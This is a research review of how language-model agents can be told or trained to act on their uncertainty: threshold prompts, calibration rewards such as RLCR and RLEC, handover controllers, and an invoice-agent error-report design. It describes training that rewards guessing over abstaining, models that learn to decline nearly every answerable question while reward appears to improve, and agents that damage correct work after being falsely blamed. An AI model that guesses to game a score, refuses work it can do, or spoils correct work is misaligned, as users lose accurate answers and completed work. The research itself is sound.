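An operator can also state the threshold directly, so the model doesn't have to calculate it. This idea has attracted attention as a way to stop models making things up. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess partly because most tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, a guess can raise a model's score but can't lower it. Developers who choose models by these scores will therefore tend to choose models that guess.

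In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues proposed putting the scoring rule in each question. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0 and abstaining earns 0.75, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. A 3-point penalty under RiskEval's scoring gives the same threshold.

They tested this on four leading models from late 2025, using 4,326 short factual questions. All four abstained more as the stated threshold rose. The table shows each model's average score per question on the version of the scale with penalties, where a model that always abstains scores 0.

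| Penalty for a wrong answer | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, rule not stated | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 1, rule stated (threshold 50%) | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| 3, rule stated (threshold 75%) | −0.05 | −0.31 | −0.17 | −0.20 |
| 9, rule stated (threshold 90%) | −1.50 | −1.34 | −1.19 | −1.01 |

Stating the rule raised every model's score when the penalty was 1. At the higher penalties, all four would have done better by never answering, so they became more cautious, but not nearly enough. They may still have followed the threshold, because a model that is 95% sure of answers that are right only 75% of the time could follow the instruction exactly and lose points.

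The researchers also had each model answer every question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This raised the scores further at every penalty. With a penalty of 1, for example, Gemini's rose from 0.46 to 0.55. Unlike a general rule about when to abstain, disagreement provides evidence about a particular answer.

### More abstention without following the threshold

A model that abstains more after reading a threshold may be reacting to the words around the number rather than to the number itself. Moon (2026) tested this possibility in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. The main tests used 12 versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and 500 short factual questions. Moon kept the threshold at 75% and changed the rest of the prompt.

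| Prompt | Average abstention |
| --- | --- |
| Rule in its original wording | 20% |
| Same rule, plus "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" | 91% |
| Rule stated as point penalties | 24% |
| Two paraphrases of the rule | 35% and 10% |
| Original rule, plus "Keep your reply to a few words" | 9% |
| No threshold, only an instruction to say "I don't know" if unsure | 55% |

With the "I abstain" line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% had almost no effect, lowering abstention by only 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, abstention fell by 5.5 points, when it should have risen.

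The models with the "I abstain" line already abstained on 93% of questions at the 50% threshold, which left little room for an increase. But Moon also tested eight other models, with up to 32 billion parameters. Four of these abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line, and raising the threshold increased their abstention rate by at most 3.4 points.

The small models may also have thought nearly all their answers were less than 50% likely to be right. Abstaining at every threshold would then follow the rule, but their estimates would be poor. Moon asked the models whether each answer was true, used marked answers to turn their replies into probabilities, and applied the 50% threshold outside the models. This method kept 46% of the answers, and 71% of those were right. It was less reliable when the marked answers came from a different set of questions. In one such test, with a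 threshold of 75%, it scored worse than always abstaining.

Without the "I abstain" line, models declined to answer at one threshold but answered at a stricter one on an average of 13.5% of questions. This is inconsistent with following the rule, unless the threshold changes a model's estimate of its own accuracy.

### Small models with the probability supplied

Moon also ran a test in which the models didn't have to estimate anything. For each of 50 questions, Moon gave each model its own answer, the probability that the answer was right (from 20% to 95%) and the threshold. The model then had to pick one letter to give the answer or another to abstain, without reasoning first.

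The small models barely responded to the threshold. On a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means following it exactly, they averaged 0.04. Even a model that switched gradually around the right point could score only about 0.2, but 0.04 is still low. The final version of OLMo 3 7B, one of the more responsive models, switched from abstaining to answering at a stated probability of 55% when the threshold was 50%, and at 68% when the threshold was 90%.

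Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave about as much weight to their own judgement of the answer as to the probability in the prompt, while OLMo 3 relied almost entirely on the prompt. So a model can rely on a figure about its accuracy and still fail to compare it with the threshold. The models did better, averaging 0.18, when Moon left out the question and answer and gave only the numbers. Seeing a real answer may have made it harder for them to treat the task as a comparison of two numbers.

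Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 when shown a real answer. But when they judged their own answers without being given a probability, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention rate by only about 3 points, even with the "I abstain" line.

Moon then trained OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain according to the threshold, using examples at 50% and 90%. At a new threshold of 30%, the model answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at 50%. A version trained on four thresholds did better, answering 64% of questions at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But when Moon added the request for a short reply, the share this version answered at the 75% threshold rose from 5% to 93%.

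Training Qwen3.5-9B gave much better, near-perfect results, but Qwen's task was much easier because the prompt supplied the accuracy and the model wrote out the calculation before deciding. OLMo had to judge its own chances of being right and reply immediately.

### Choosing between a person and an algorithm

An agent that hands over a task may also have to choose who gets it. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) tested whether models choose the more accurate helper. A model read ten past predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the actual outcomes, then bet $100 on which one would get the next prediction right. One had been right nine times out of ten and the other five. The prompt didn't state either accuracy, so the models had to work it out from the records.

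In mid-2024, the models favoured the algorithm. When the human had the better record, the smaller model in each family bet on the algorithm about 68% of the time, and the larger one about 26% of the time. The word "algorithm" seems to have caused this preference, since the models showed no consistent preference when the researchers called both predictors algorithms. But when the researchers asked the same models how much they trusted human experts and algorithms, the models gave the experts higher ratings.

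This bias had largely disappeared by January 2026, when Bo and colleagues repeated the experiment with models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their results imply that even the smaller models bet on the human about 93% of the time when the human had the better record. A slight preference for the algorithm may remain, but the evidence for it is borderline. Newer models can evidently use a short record to choose between two helpers. However, neither record was the model's own, and the gap between nine and five correct predictions is easy to see.

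### What separates the successes from the failures

The evidence is strongest for the effect of reasoning, because two teams tested the same models with and without it. With reasoning, Qwen3-8B rose from 20% to 94% in the box game, and models that knew both the accuracy and the cost improved by 11 to 15 points on escalation decisions. The lack of reasoning may also explain why Moon's small models failed even when given the probability. Qwen3-8B is no larger than some of those models, yet it could weigh probabilities against costs when allowed to reason. Nobody appears to have repeated Moon's test with reasoning allowed, so this explanation remains a guess.

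Reasoning helps much less if the model lacks a good estimate of its accuracy. In the box game, reasoning helped little without the probabilities. Moon tested a reasoning version of OLMo 3 on 100 questions, and its abstention rate rose only from 35% to 38% when the threshold rose from 75% to 90%, which could easily be chance. Reasoning also isn't always necessary. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o responded to the stated threshold mostly without reasoning. But Moon points out that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions even when the threshold was only 10%.

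Larger models were usually better at applying a number. They chose the better predictor more often in the betting experiment, and in three of Moon's model families the larger model responded more to the threshold when it also had the probability. The leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested all adjusted in the right direction, but they are newer and reason by default, so size may not explain the result. Size didn't predict the switching points in the eight-model experiment, but this doesn't contradict the pattern, because a switching point measures how cautious a model is, and a model can be very cautious without being bad at arithmetic.

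The effect of stating a cost is harder to judge. GPT-5-mini's share of correct decisions rose 11 points when the prompt said that a mistake cost four times as much as an escalation, but in RiskEval it answered nearly everything, however high the penalty. One difference is that the escalation prompt gave the model an accuracy figure to weigh against the cost, while in RiskEval it had to estimate its own accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tried only one cost in their prompts, so GPT-5-mini may have responded to the mention of a cost and not to its size.

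Wording can easily hide all of these effects. In Moon's small models, abstention ranged from 9% to 91% when the wording changed but the threshold stayed at 75%. If an operator adds a paragraph about error rates to an agent's instructions and the agent starts to decline more work, the cause may be the paragraph's mention of declining rather than the error rates. The operator can check by changing only the number in the paragraph.

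## Training models to act on their uncertainty

A developer who has measured a model's errors can use them to train the model instead of describing them in its prompt. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This can make a model's stated confidence much more accurate. Teaching a model to decide for itself when to answer has been harder, though a method published in October 2026 did it fairly well.

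### Why ordinary training rewards guessing

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward has the same flaw as the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticised, because a model with a 10% chance of being right gets 0.1 on average by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know". The model's stated confidence doesn't affect the reward, so nothing in the training keeps that confidence accurate.

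In MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, the researcher Isha Puri says that models trained with the ordinary reward "become more capable and more overconfident at the same time". Her team's results support this only for tasks outside the training. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. After training with the ordinary reward, the model's calibration error on six unfamiliar sets of questions rose from 40 to 46 percentage points. On HotpotQA itself, it fell from 53 to 37 because the model got many more answers right.

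### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues' alternative is RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and earns

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The subtracted part is the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
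| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

Claiming certainty earns slightly more when the answer is right (1 instead of 0.84) but loses far more when it is wrong. If p is the chance of being right and q is the confidence the model states, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². The penalty (q − p)² is zero only when the model states p honestly. Because p² grows with p, the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Without the reward for correctness, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

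| Qwen2.5-7B | Before training | Ordinary reward | RLCR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA: correct | 40% | 63% | 62% |
| HotpotQA: calibration error (points) | 53 | 37 | 3 |
| HotpotQA: AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Six unfamiliar sets: correct | 53% | 54% | 56% |
| Six unfamiliar sets: calibration error (points) | 40 | 46 | 21 |
| Six unfamiliar sets: AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The rise in AUROC is the most interesting result here, because feedback to doctors mostly failed to improve discrimination. The ordinarily trained model already had some of the information needed to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. On HotpotQA, the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answers had an AUROC of 0.72, so RLCR may mainly have taught the model to use that information when stating its confidence. On the unfamiliar questions, though, answer probabilities had an AUROC of only 0.60,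 so the training seems to have added something there.

A calibration error of 21 points is still large. When asked the same unfamiliar question repeatedly, the RLCR model sometimes gave incompatible answers with confidences that added up to more than 100%.

### Scoring agreement instead of a number

*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model trained with RLCR stated different confidences for answers with the same meaning. The paper's variant, CSR, trains the model without having it state a confidence. The model answers each question several times. Right answers earn a reward, and every answer also earns a bonus. For a right answer, the bonus is the share of the other answers that agree with it, and for a wrong answer, it is the share that disagree.

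Suppose a model answers a question eight times, giving Paris five times, Lyon twice and Nice once, and Paris is right. A right answer earns a bonus equal to the share of the other seven answers it agrees with, so each Paris answer gets 4/7. A wrong answer's bonus is the share it disagrees with, which is 6/7 for each Lyon answer and 1 for Nice. If the bonus and the reward for correctness have equal weight, each Paris answer earns a total of 1.57, each Lyon answer 0.86 and Nice 1. Over time, this should make right answers agree more often and wrong ones less often, so that agreement between sampled answers becomes a better measure of confidence.

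Yu and colleagues trained a Llama, a Qwen and a Mistral model on HotpotQA questions and tested them on three other question sets as well. The table shows averages across the three models.

| | Before training, sampled answers | RLCR, stated confidence | CSR, sampled answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA: calibration error (points) | 29 | 21 | 10 |
| HotpotQA: AUROC | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
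| Three unfamiliar sets: calibration error (points) | 19 | 17 | 12 |
| Three unfamiliar sets: AUROC | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

CSR beats RLCR throughout, but part of its lead in AUROC comes from sampling, which distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than RLCR's stated confidence even before any training. Sampling also requires the model to answer each question several times.

### Reporting confidence and deciding

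RLCR and CSR improve a model's confidence estimates but leave the decision to someone else. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, similarly distinguish training a model's description of itself to match its behaviour from training its behaviour to match the description.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train Qwen3-4B both to report its uncertainty and to decide when to abstain, using about 17,000 maths problems. To train decisions, they put a random threshold t in each prompt and gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. This failed, as the model abstained about equally often at every threshold, including 0, where a wrong answer carried no penalty.

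They had more success training the model to state its confidence and applying the threshold afterwards. Under this rule, a model that states 60% answers at every threshold below 60% and abstains at every threshold above it. They derived their reward differently from RLCR's, by averaging the rescaled payoffs over all thresholds, but the formula is the same. Under this reward, a model that hasn't seen the threshold does best by stating its confidence honestly.

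On very hard maths problems, this training raised the AUROC from 0.72 to 0.90, compared with 0.79 for ordinary training. On obscure factual questions, which weren't in the training, it raised the AUROC from 0.56 to 0.70 and cut calibration error from 82 to 46 points, which Wu and colleagues note is about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. But the model is still of little use on such questions, because it is right only 6% of the time and overstates its chances by 46 points.

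In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B on competition maths, each with a different fixed penalty for wrong answers. The last two columns give the points each copy would earn per hundred problems.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Points if a mistake costs 1 | Points if a mistake costs 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
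| 0 | 89% | 11% | almost none | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 88% | 6% | 6% | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | 63% | 3% | 34% | 60 | 35 |

A penalty of 1 seems worthwhile, since it removed almost half the mistakes and only about one right answer in a hundred. But each copy suits only one level of risk. When Mohamadi and colleagues instead trained a single model with varying penalties stated in the prompt, its abstention rate rose by only 8 points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across the separate copies. It did slightly worse than a model trained on the average penalty, as if it had learned to respond to the average rather than the penalty in the prompt.

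### Why the threshold disappeared

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces Wu's failure to a simple cause. Wu's training method has the model answer each question several times, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose six of eight answers are right and two are wrong. The rewards for right and wrong answers are 1 and −1 at a threshold of 50%, and 1 and −9 at 90%. After subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation, both cases give 0.58 for each right answer and −1.73 for each wrong one. The size of the penalty was supposed to teach the model about the threshold, but here it has no effect. It makes a difference only when a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, which rarely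 happened.

He and colleagues left out the division, so the penalty grew without limit as the threshold approached 100%, and a few huge penalties could dominate the training. To prevent this, they gradually scaled down both rewards and penalties at high thresholds. By the end, a right answer at a threshold of 90% earned 0.1 and a wrong one lost 0.9, which kept the break-even point at 90%.

A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with this method, RLEC, did respond to the threshold. Across eight tests, raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased abstention from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the answered questions from about 68% to 81%. The effect disappeared when the researchers put the division back, which is good evidence for their explanation. That explanation may not account for Mohamadi's weak result, because at least some of that team's experiments used a method without the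 division. Unlike the fine-tuning on cost calculations, RLEC doesn't give the model an accuracy figure, so the model has to judge its own chances of being right.

He and colleagues also compared RLEC with RLCR plus an outside threshold. Neither is clearly better so far. They used a score that rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones according to the threshold. RLCR scored higher with the 4-billion-parameter model (0.173 against 0.153), and RLEC scored higher with a 30-billion-parameter one (0.188 against 0.146). RLEC allows finer control, since the RLCR model stated confidence only in steps of 10 points.

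### Models that stop answering

Penalties can also teach a model to abstain from everything. In an experiment with logic puzzles, Mohamadi and colleagues found that a penalty of 20 had this effect. With a penalty of 10, the model at one point abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles but ended up abstaining on only about 10% of them.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how a model can get stuck declining almost every question. This can happen when the training questions are hard enough that answering all of them loses points on average. Training then makes the model less willing to answer even easy questions, because the same internal machinery handles easy and hard ones. Once the model almost never answers, it almost never earns a reward for being right, so the reward no longer moves it back towards answering. Developers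 often add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, but Che and colleagues prove that the penalty's corrective effect fades at the same rate as the reward's. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero towards zero, so the training appears to be going well.

The researchers reproduced this in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. On questions the model could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps in all three runs. When they forced it to answer those questions, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. The drop did not happen when they removed the rewards and penalties for the hard questions. A 7-billion-parameter model also stopped answering within ten steps, and took more than 6,000 steps to start again.

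He's model kept answering, possibly because its training included low thresholds and did not penalize wrong answers in a tenth of the examples.

Che and colleagues recommend making the model answer every question in training, rewarding honest confidence, and applying the threshold only in use. They give correctness twice the weight it has in RLCR. This might help because, by the formula above, a model with honest confidence and a chance p of being right earns an average RLCR reward of p². Raising p from 0% to 10% adds only 0.01, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17, so RLCR adds little reward for improving on the hardest questions. With the extra weight, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions it would answer at the chosen threshold rose from 47% to about 80%.

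### Handing over partway through a task

An agent can waste a lot of work before it finds out that it should have asked for help. Shaikh tested a way to stop earlier, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen programming model that could hand its task to a 7-billion-parameter one. As the small model wrote code, a separate estimator calculated the model's chance of success from how unsure the model was of each next token (a word or part of a word). If this estimate fell below 50%, the small model stopped and the larger one took over.

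| 257 short Python tasks | Solved | Tokens written, compared with the small model alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small model alone | 62.3% | 1.00 |
| Hand over after finishing | 75.0% | 1.41 |
| Hand over partway | 74.7% | 0.98 |

The small model handed over 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through. The saving is smaller than the table suggests, because the table counts tokens from both models equally. If the larger model's tokens cost five times as much (it has nearly five times as many parameters), handing over partway would cost roughly twice as much as using the small model alone. It would still be much cheaper than letting the small model finish before handing over.

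Stopping early also means deciding on weaker evidence. The estimator's AUROC was only 0.51 at the start of a task and reached 0.76 at the end. The larger model solved just 54 of the 97 tasks that the small one failed, which supports the earlier concern that helpers struggle with the same cases. In a simulation, Shaikh added failures that looked like successes to the estimator. When these made up 30% of failures, accuracy fell from 95% to 86%, and the agent asked for help less often.

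The experiment on real models ran only once, with one pair of models, and Shaikh chose the operating point using the same tasks. The larger model attempted every task from scratch, so nobody has tested whether the small model's unfinished work would help or mislead it.

### Training compared with telling

Damani and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. On HotpotQA, prompting the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only from 37 to 34 points. The RLCR model's error was 9 points without this analysis and 3 points with it.

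But the prompt didn't tell the model its error rate, and doing so could have helped a great deal. The model was right 63% of the time and overconfident by 37 points, so it must have claimed near-certainty for almost every answer. If it had been told the 63% figure and given that as its confidence in every answer, its calibration error would have been close to zero. The main advantage of training a model over telling it its error rate is therefore that training makes it better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, which a single figure can't do.

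Training a model to act on its uncertainty takes far more resources than telling it its error rates. Damani and colleagues used 20,000 questions and He and colleagues used 30,000, all with answers that a program could check. Many operators don't have a collection like this, or use a model whose developer doesn't let them train it this way. A separate estimator like Shaikh's takes fewer resources, but it needs the probabilities of individual tokens, which many commercial services don't provide.

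What a model learns in training also transfers only partly to new kinds of questions. RLCR's calibration error was seven times larger on unfamiliar questions than on HotpotQA. RLEC, trained on maths and HotpotQA, fell short of the requested accuracy by an average of 38 points on one set of obscure factual questions, and would have scored better there by never answering. An error rate has a similar limit, since a rate measured on invoices is little help in predicting errors on contracts. None of these experiments trained an agent to check its work during a long job, so an operator who tried that would be going well beyond the evidence.

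Both kinds of information go out of date when the model or its work changes. Once someone has measured a new figure, an operator can update the prompt in a minute, but moving to a new model usually means repeating the training. The penalty for mistakes can change too. If it became small, Mohamadi's most cautious copy would earn 60 points per hundred problems where another copy would earn 81, and its operator would have to switch models. With RLCR or a separate estimator, the operator would only have to change the threshold.

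A bad prompt can make a model abstain from nearly every question, as one of Moon's did. The operator can fix this by deleting the line that caused it, but the habit is much harder to remove if the model learned it in training. Developers who train with penalties should therefore keep testing the model on questions it can already answer, and stop training if it begins to decline them, even if the average reward is still rising.

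## Designing an error-rate report for an agent and testing it

An operator who wants to tell an agent its error rate has to decide which rate to give. Suppose the invoice agent's mistakes cluster on one kind of invoice. Ninety of every hundred invoices are routine, and the agent gets 2% of them wrong. The other ten come from foreign suppliers, and it gets 42% of those wrong. On average, that makes 1.8 mistakes on routine invoices and 4.2 on foreign ones, or 6 in total. As before, a mistake costs $50 and a check costs $5. Assume for now that a check catches every mistake.

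| What the agent checks | Cost of checks | Cost of remaining mistakes | Total per hundred invoices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | $0 | $300 | $300 |
| Everything | $500 | $0 | $500 |
| Half, at random | $250 | $150 | $400 |
| Only foreign invoices | $50 | $90 | $140 |

An agent told only the overall rate of 6% still has no reason to check any invoice, and checking half of them at random out of caution still adds $100. The separate rates are useful because they lie on opposite sides of the 10% threshold. A check prevents an average loss of $21 on a foreign invoice and $1 on a routine one, and only the $21 is more than the check costs. The agent should therefore check only the foreign invoices, which cuts the total cost by more than half.

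### Whether a check would help

If a check catches only a fifth of mistakes, it saves $4.20 on the average foreign invoice, which is less than the $5 it costs. The agent should then approve foreign invoices unchecked, even though it gets 42% of them wrong. The check has to catch at least 24% of the mistakes to pay for itself.

Agents' checks of their own work can miss many errors. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examined ten agents that work through a computer's command line and found that they checked nearly everything they produced. When a check signalled an error, there was one 93% of the time, but when it signalled no error, the solution was right only 52% of the time. A rough calculation from the paper's averages suggests that the checks caught about 60% of the wrong solutions. An invoice check that caught the same share of errors would save about $12.60 on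 a foreign invoice, so it would still be worth paying $5 for.

Even an expert can't rescue every task that an agent is likely to fail. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed agents' runs on simulated household tasks up to a certain moment, then compared the results of letting the agent continue, handing the task to an idealised expert, and quitting. When the predicted risk of failure was above 70%, handing over was the best option 46% of the time and quitting was the best 48% of the time. A rule that hands over whenever failure is likely would therefore hand over many tasks that the agent should quit.

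An agent's confidence score can become better calibrated without improving the decisions based on it. Zhang and colleagues recalibrated one agent's score, which cut its calibration error from 46 percentage points to less than 1, but the decisions were no better because the score still ranked the cases in the same order.

Predicting the benefit of handing over did help. The researchers trained one predictor to estimate whether the agent would fail and another to estimate how well a handover would turn out, using the same information and statistical method for both. Regret, the average gap between the result of the chosen option and that of the best one, was 0.51 with the first predictor and 0.09 with the second.

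A live test on 300 new tasks used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the helper. A controller trained on the outcomes of handovers handed over 35% of the tasks, and the agent or its helper completed 45% of all tasks. A controller that responded to the risk of failure handed over 48%, and the agent or its helper completed 37%. When every task was handed over, the helper completed 40%.

The gains were much smaller when the only alternative was for the same model to recheck its own answer. On school maths problems, regret fell by only 0.03. Replacing the recheck with the correct answer raised the gain to 0.13, so the weak recheck had probably limited it. In the live test, the better controller also had little advantage over quitting every task at the start. With 1 point for a success and −1 for a failure, it scored only 0.03 points more per task.

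The agents in this study were small models from 2024, and a separate program made the decisions. The results are therefore good evidence about which information is worth having, but they don't show whether an agent would use this information if it were in its prompt.

An operator can measure the benefit of an invoice check without replaying anything. The operator runs the check on old foreign invoices, counting how many of the agent's mistakes it catches and how many correct invoices it makes wrong. If it catches 30 of 50 mistakes, its true catch rate is probably between 45% and 74%, well above the 24% it needs.

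### From what to measure to when to show it

Clinical research suggests a starting point for most of the other choices. The table pairs each clinical finding, mostly from Cochrane, with a counterpart for the invoice agent. Some features linked to larger effects, such as a local champion whom the recipient already knows, have no obvious counterpart.

| Choice | Clinical finding | Counterpart for the invoice agent | Tested on agents? |
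| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What to measure | Effects were larger with individual data and where performance was poor | The agent's own costly mistakes | Partly, with one small model |
| How many cases | Some clinicians dismissed figures based on few patients | Enough to show which side of the threshold the rate is on | No |
| How finely to split | Individual data did better than team data, but the number of measures made no clear difference | Separate rates for routine and foreign invoices | Partly: models respond to figures by type, but nobody appears to have compared these with an overall rate |
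| How recent | Repeated reports went with smaller effects, perhaps because those programmes were cheaper | A new measurement when the model or the work changes | No |
| What to compare with | Effects were larger with top peers or a benchmark as the comparison | The threshold for checking | Yes, with mixed results |
| Which action to name | Effects were larger with specific action plans | Comparing the invoice with the order | Partly, with a rule about changing finished work |
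| When to show it | Clinicians usually read feedback when no patient is in front of them, but this is only common practice | After the agent drafts a decision and before it pays | Only with warnings about the current task |

The operator should count the mistakes that cost money, and measure them in the software the agent will use, because the same model can behave differently in other software. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, gave 14 recent models tasks in which a message or file falsely blamed the agent's correct work for a fault. Grok 4.5 damaged that work in 27% of runs in one agent program and 43% in another.

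The operator needs to audit more cases when the error rate is close to the threshold. Six mistakes in a hundred invoices are consistent with a true rate from about 2% to 13%, so the operator can't tell whether the rate is below the 10% threshold. Suppose the operator instead audits 500 invoices and finds 9 mistakes among 450 routine ones and 21 among 50 foreign ones. The 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 4% for routine invoices, which is below the threshold, and about 29% to 56% for foreign ones, which is above it.

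Finer splits soon leave too few cases in each group. If the 50 foreign invoices were in five currencies, each currency would have only about ten. A further split is worth making only if some of the new groups might fall on the other side of the threshold. If the agent should check every foreign invoice anyway, a separate rate for each currency doesn't help it. The operator should also choose the groups before looking at the mistakes, or confirm them on new invoices, because anyone who searches through enough suppliers, amounts and dates will find a group with a high error rate by chance.

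An outdated error rate can also cost money. If a new model got only 4% of foreign invoices wrong, an agent that still read 42% in its prompt would spend $50 per hundred invoices on checks that save $20. The clinical trials offer little guidance on this because a doctor is the same person next quarter, while an operator may have switched to a different model.

The most useful comparison for an agent is between its error rate and the threshold above which checking is worthwhile, because the agent mainly needs to know whether to check. The operator should calculate this threshold, since models often fail to adjust when they have to work it out from costs. If a check catches 60% of mistakes, the threshold is 5/(0.6 × 50), or about 17%. Comparing a doctor with their best colleagues shows what is achievable, but another model's error rate is useful to an agent only if it can hand invoices to that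 model.

Besides naming a specific check, the report should state what would justify changing a draft. Mao and colleagues tried a rule that required an agent to present new evidence that others could check before it undid finished work. In their tests of two models, the rule cut the share of runs with damage from 42% to 13%. An agent that has read its own error rate might also be too ready to change its work, but the rule was designed as a defence against false blame, so its effect on such an agent is unknown.

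Describing past mistakes is probably safer than copying them into the prompt. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six very small models (at most 1.7 billion parameters) just after one of their commands had failed. With the failed command still in the text, the probability that they would choose it again from four options rose from 6% to 54%. Replacing the command with a description of the failure removed about three-quarters of the effect, while an instruction not to repeat the command didn't help. Much larger models may not have this problem.

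The evidence on timing comes from warnings about the task in progress. In *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026), a separate model predicted whether an agent was about to fail. When it predicted failure, the system either warned the agent or undid its last action. On questions that required combining several facts, all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent would otherwise have succeeded straight away. But later interventions didn't help either. One model answered 57% of the questions correctly without interventions, 51% with them, and 53% when they could happen only after the fifth step.

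An invoice agent could therefore read its error rates after drafting a decision. The figures can't make the draft more careful at that point, but they can't make it worse either. In the invented example, the report might look like this:

> In November's audit of 500 invoices, you got 2% of routine invoices and 42% of foreign invoices wrong. Check an invoice if your error rate for its type is above 17%. To check it, compare its currency and amount with the order. Change your draft only if they differ.

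### A test with four arms

The operator can test the report on previously audited invoices. After the agent drafts a decision on an invoice, the operator makes four copies of the session. Each copy reads a short paragraph and then decides whether to check. The four paragraphs give the same costs, threshold and instructions for checking, and differ only in the line about past errors.

To keep the arithmetic simple, the next table again assumes a perfect check and a threshold of 10%. It also assumes that the agent checks something only if a figure gives it a reason to.

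| Arm | Error rate the agent reads | Cost per hundred invoices if it follows the figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No figure | None | $300 |
| Overall rate | 6% for every invoice | $300 |
| Rate by type | 2% for routine invoices, 42% for foreign ones | $140 |
| Shuffled rates | 2% for ninety invoices and 42% for ten, assigned at random | $320 |

The shuffled arm tests whether the agent benefits from correct information or only from reading about errors. Each line gives "your past error rate on invoices like this one", so the agent can't tell that the figure is false. If it follows the shuffled rates, it spends $50 checking ten random invoices and catches only 0.6 mistakes on average. The operator shouldn't just swap the two rates, because that would raise the average figure the agent reads from 6% to 38%, and any extra caution might be a response to the higher numbers. Since the figures in this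 arm are false, the arm must never handle real payments.

Using the same drafts in every arm makes the test much more sensitive, because the operator can ignore the invoices on which the arms agree. In an example from *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026), two systems attempted the same 100 tasks. Both succeeded on 87 and both failed on four. The new system alone succeeded on eight, and the old one alone on one. A test based on the nine tasks where they differed gives a p-value of 0.039. If the systems had attempted different sets of 100 tasks, the same success rates (95% and 88%) would have given a p-value of about 0.08.

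The main outcome is the total cost per hundred invoices, counting both the checks and the mistakes that remain. The operator should also record three things separately for routine and foreign invoices:

- how often the agent checks, according to the software's logs
- how many wrong drafts it corrects
- how many right drafts it spoils

If the operator also wants to know how accurate the agent thinks it is, the operator should ask it in a separate copy of the session, so the question can't influence the agent's decision.

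A reasonable sample would be about 300 foreign and 500 routine invoices. With four copies of each, the agent makes 3,200 decisions. By a rough calculation, the test would then have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two arms in how often the agent checks invoices, if that difference is 11 percentage points for foreign invoices or 9 points for routine ones. It would also probably show whether the report spoils 2% of the routine drafts. Spoiling that many would cost about $90 per hundred invoices, more than half of the $160 that the report could save. Foreign invoices make up far more of this sample than of the real work, so the operator has to weight the results to ninety routine invoices and ten foreign ones when calculating the cost.

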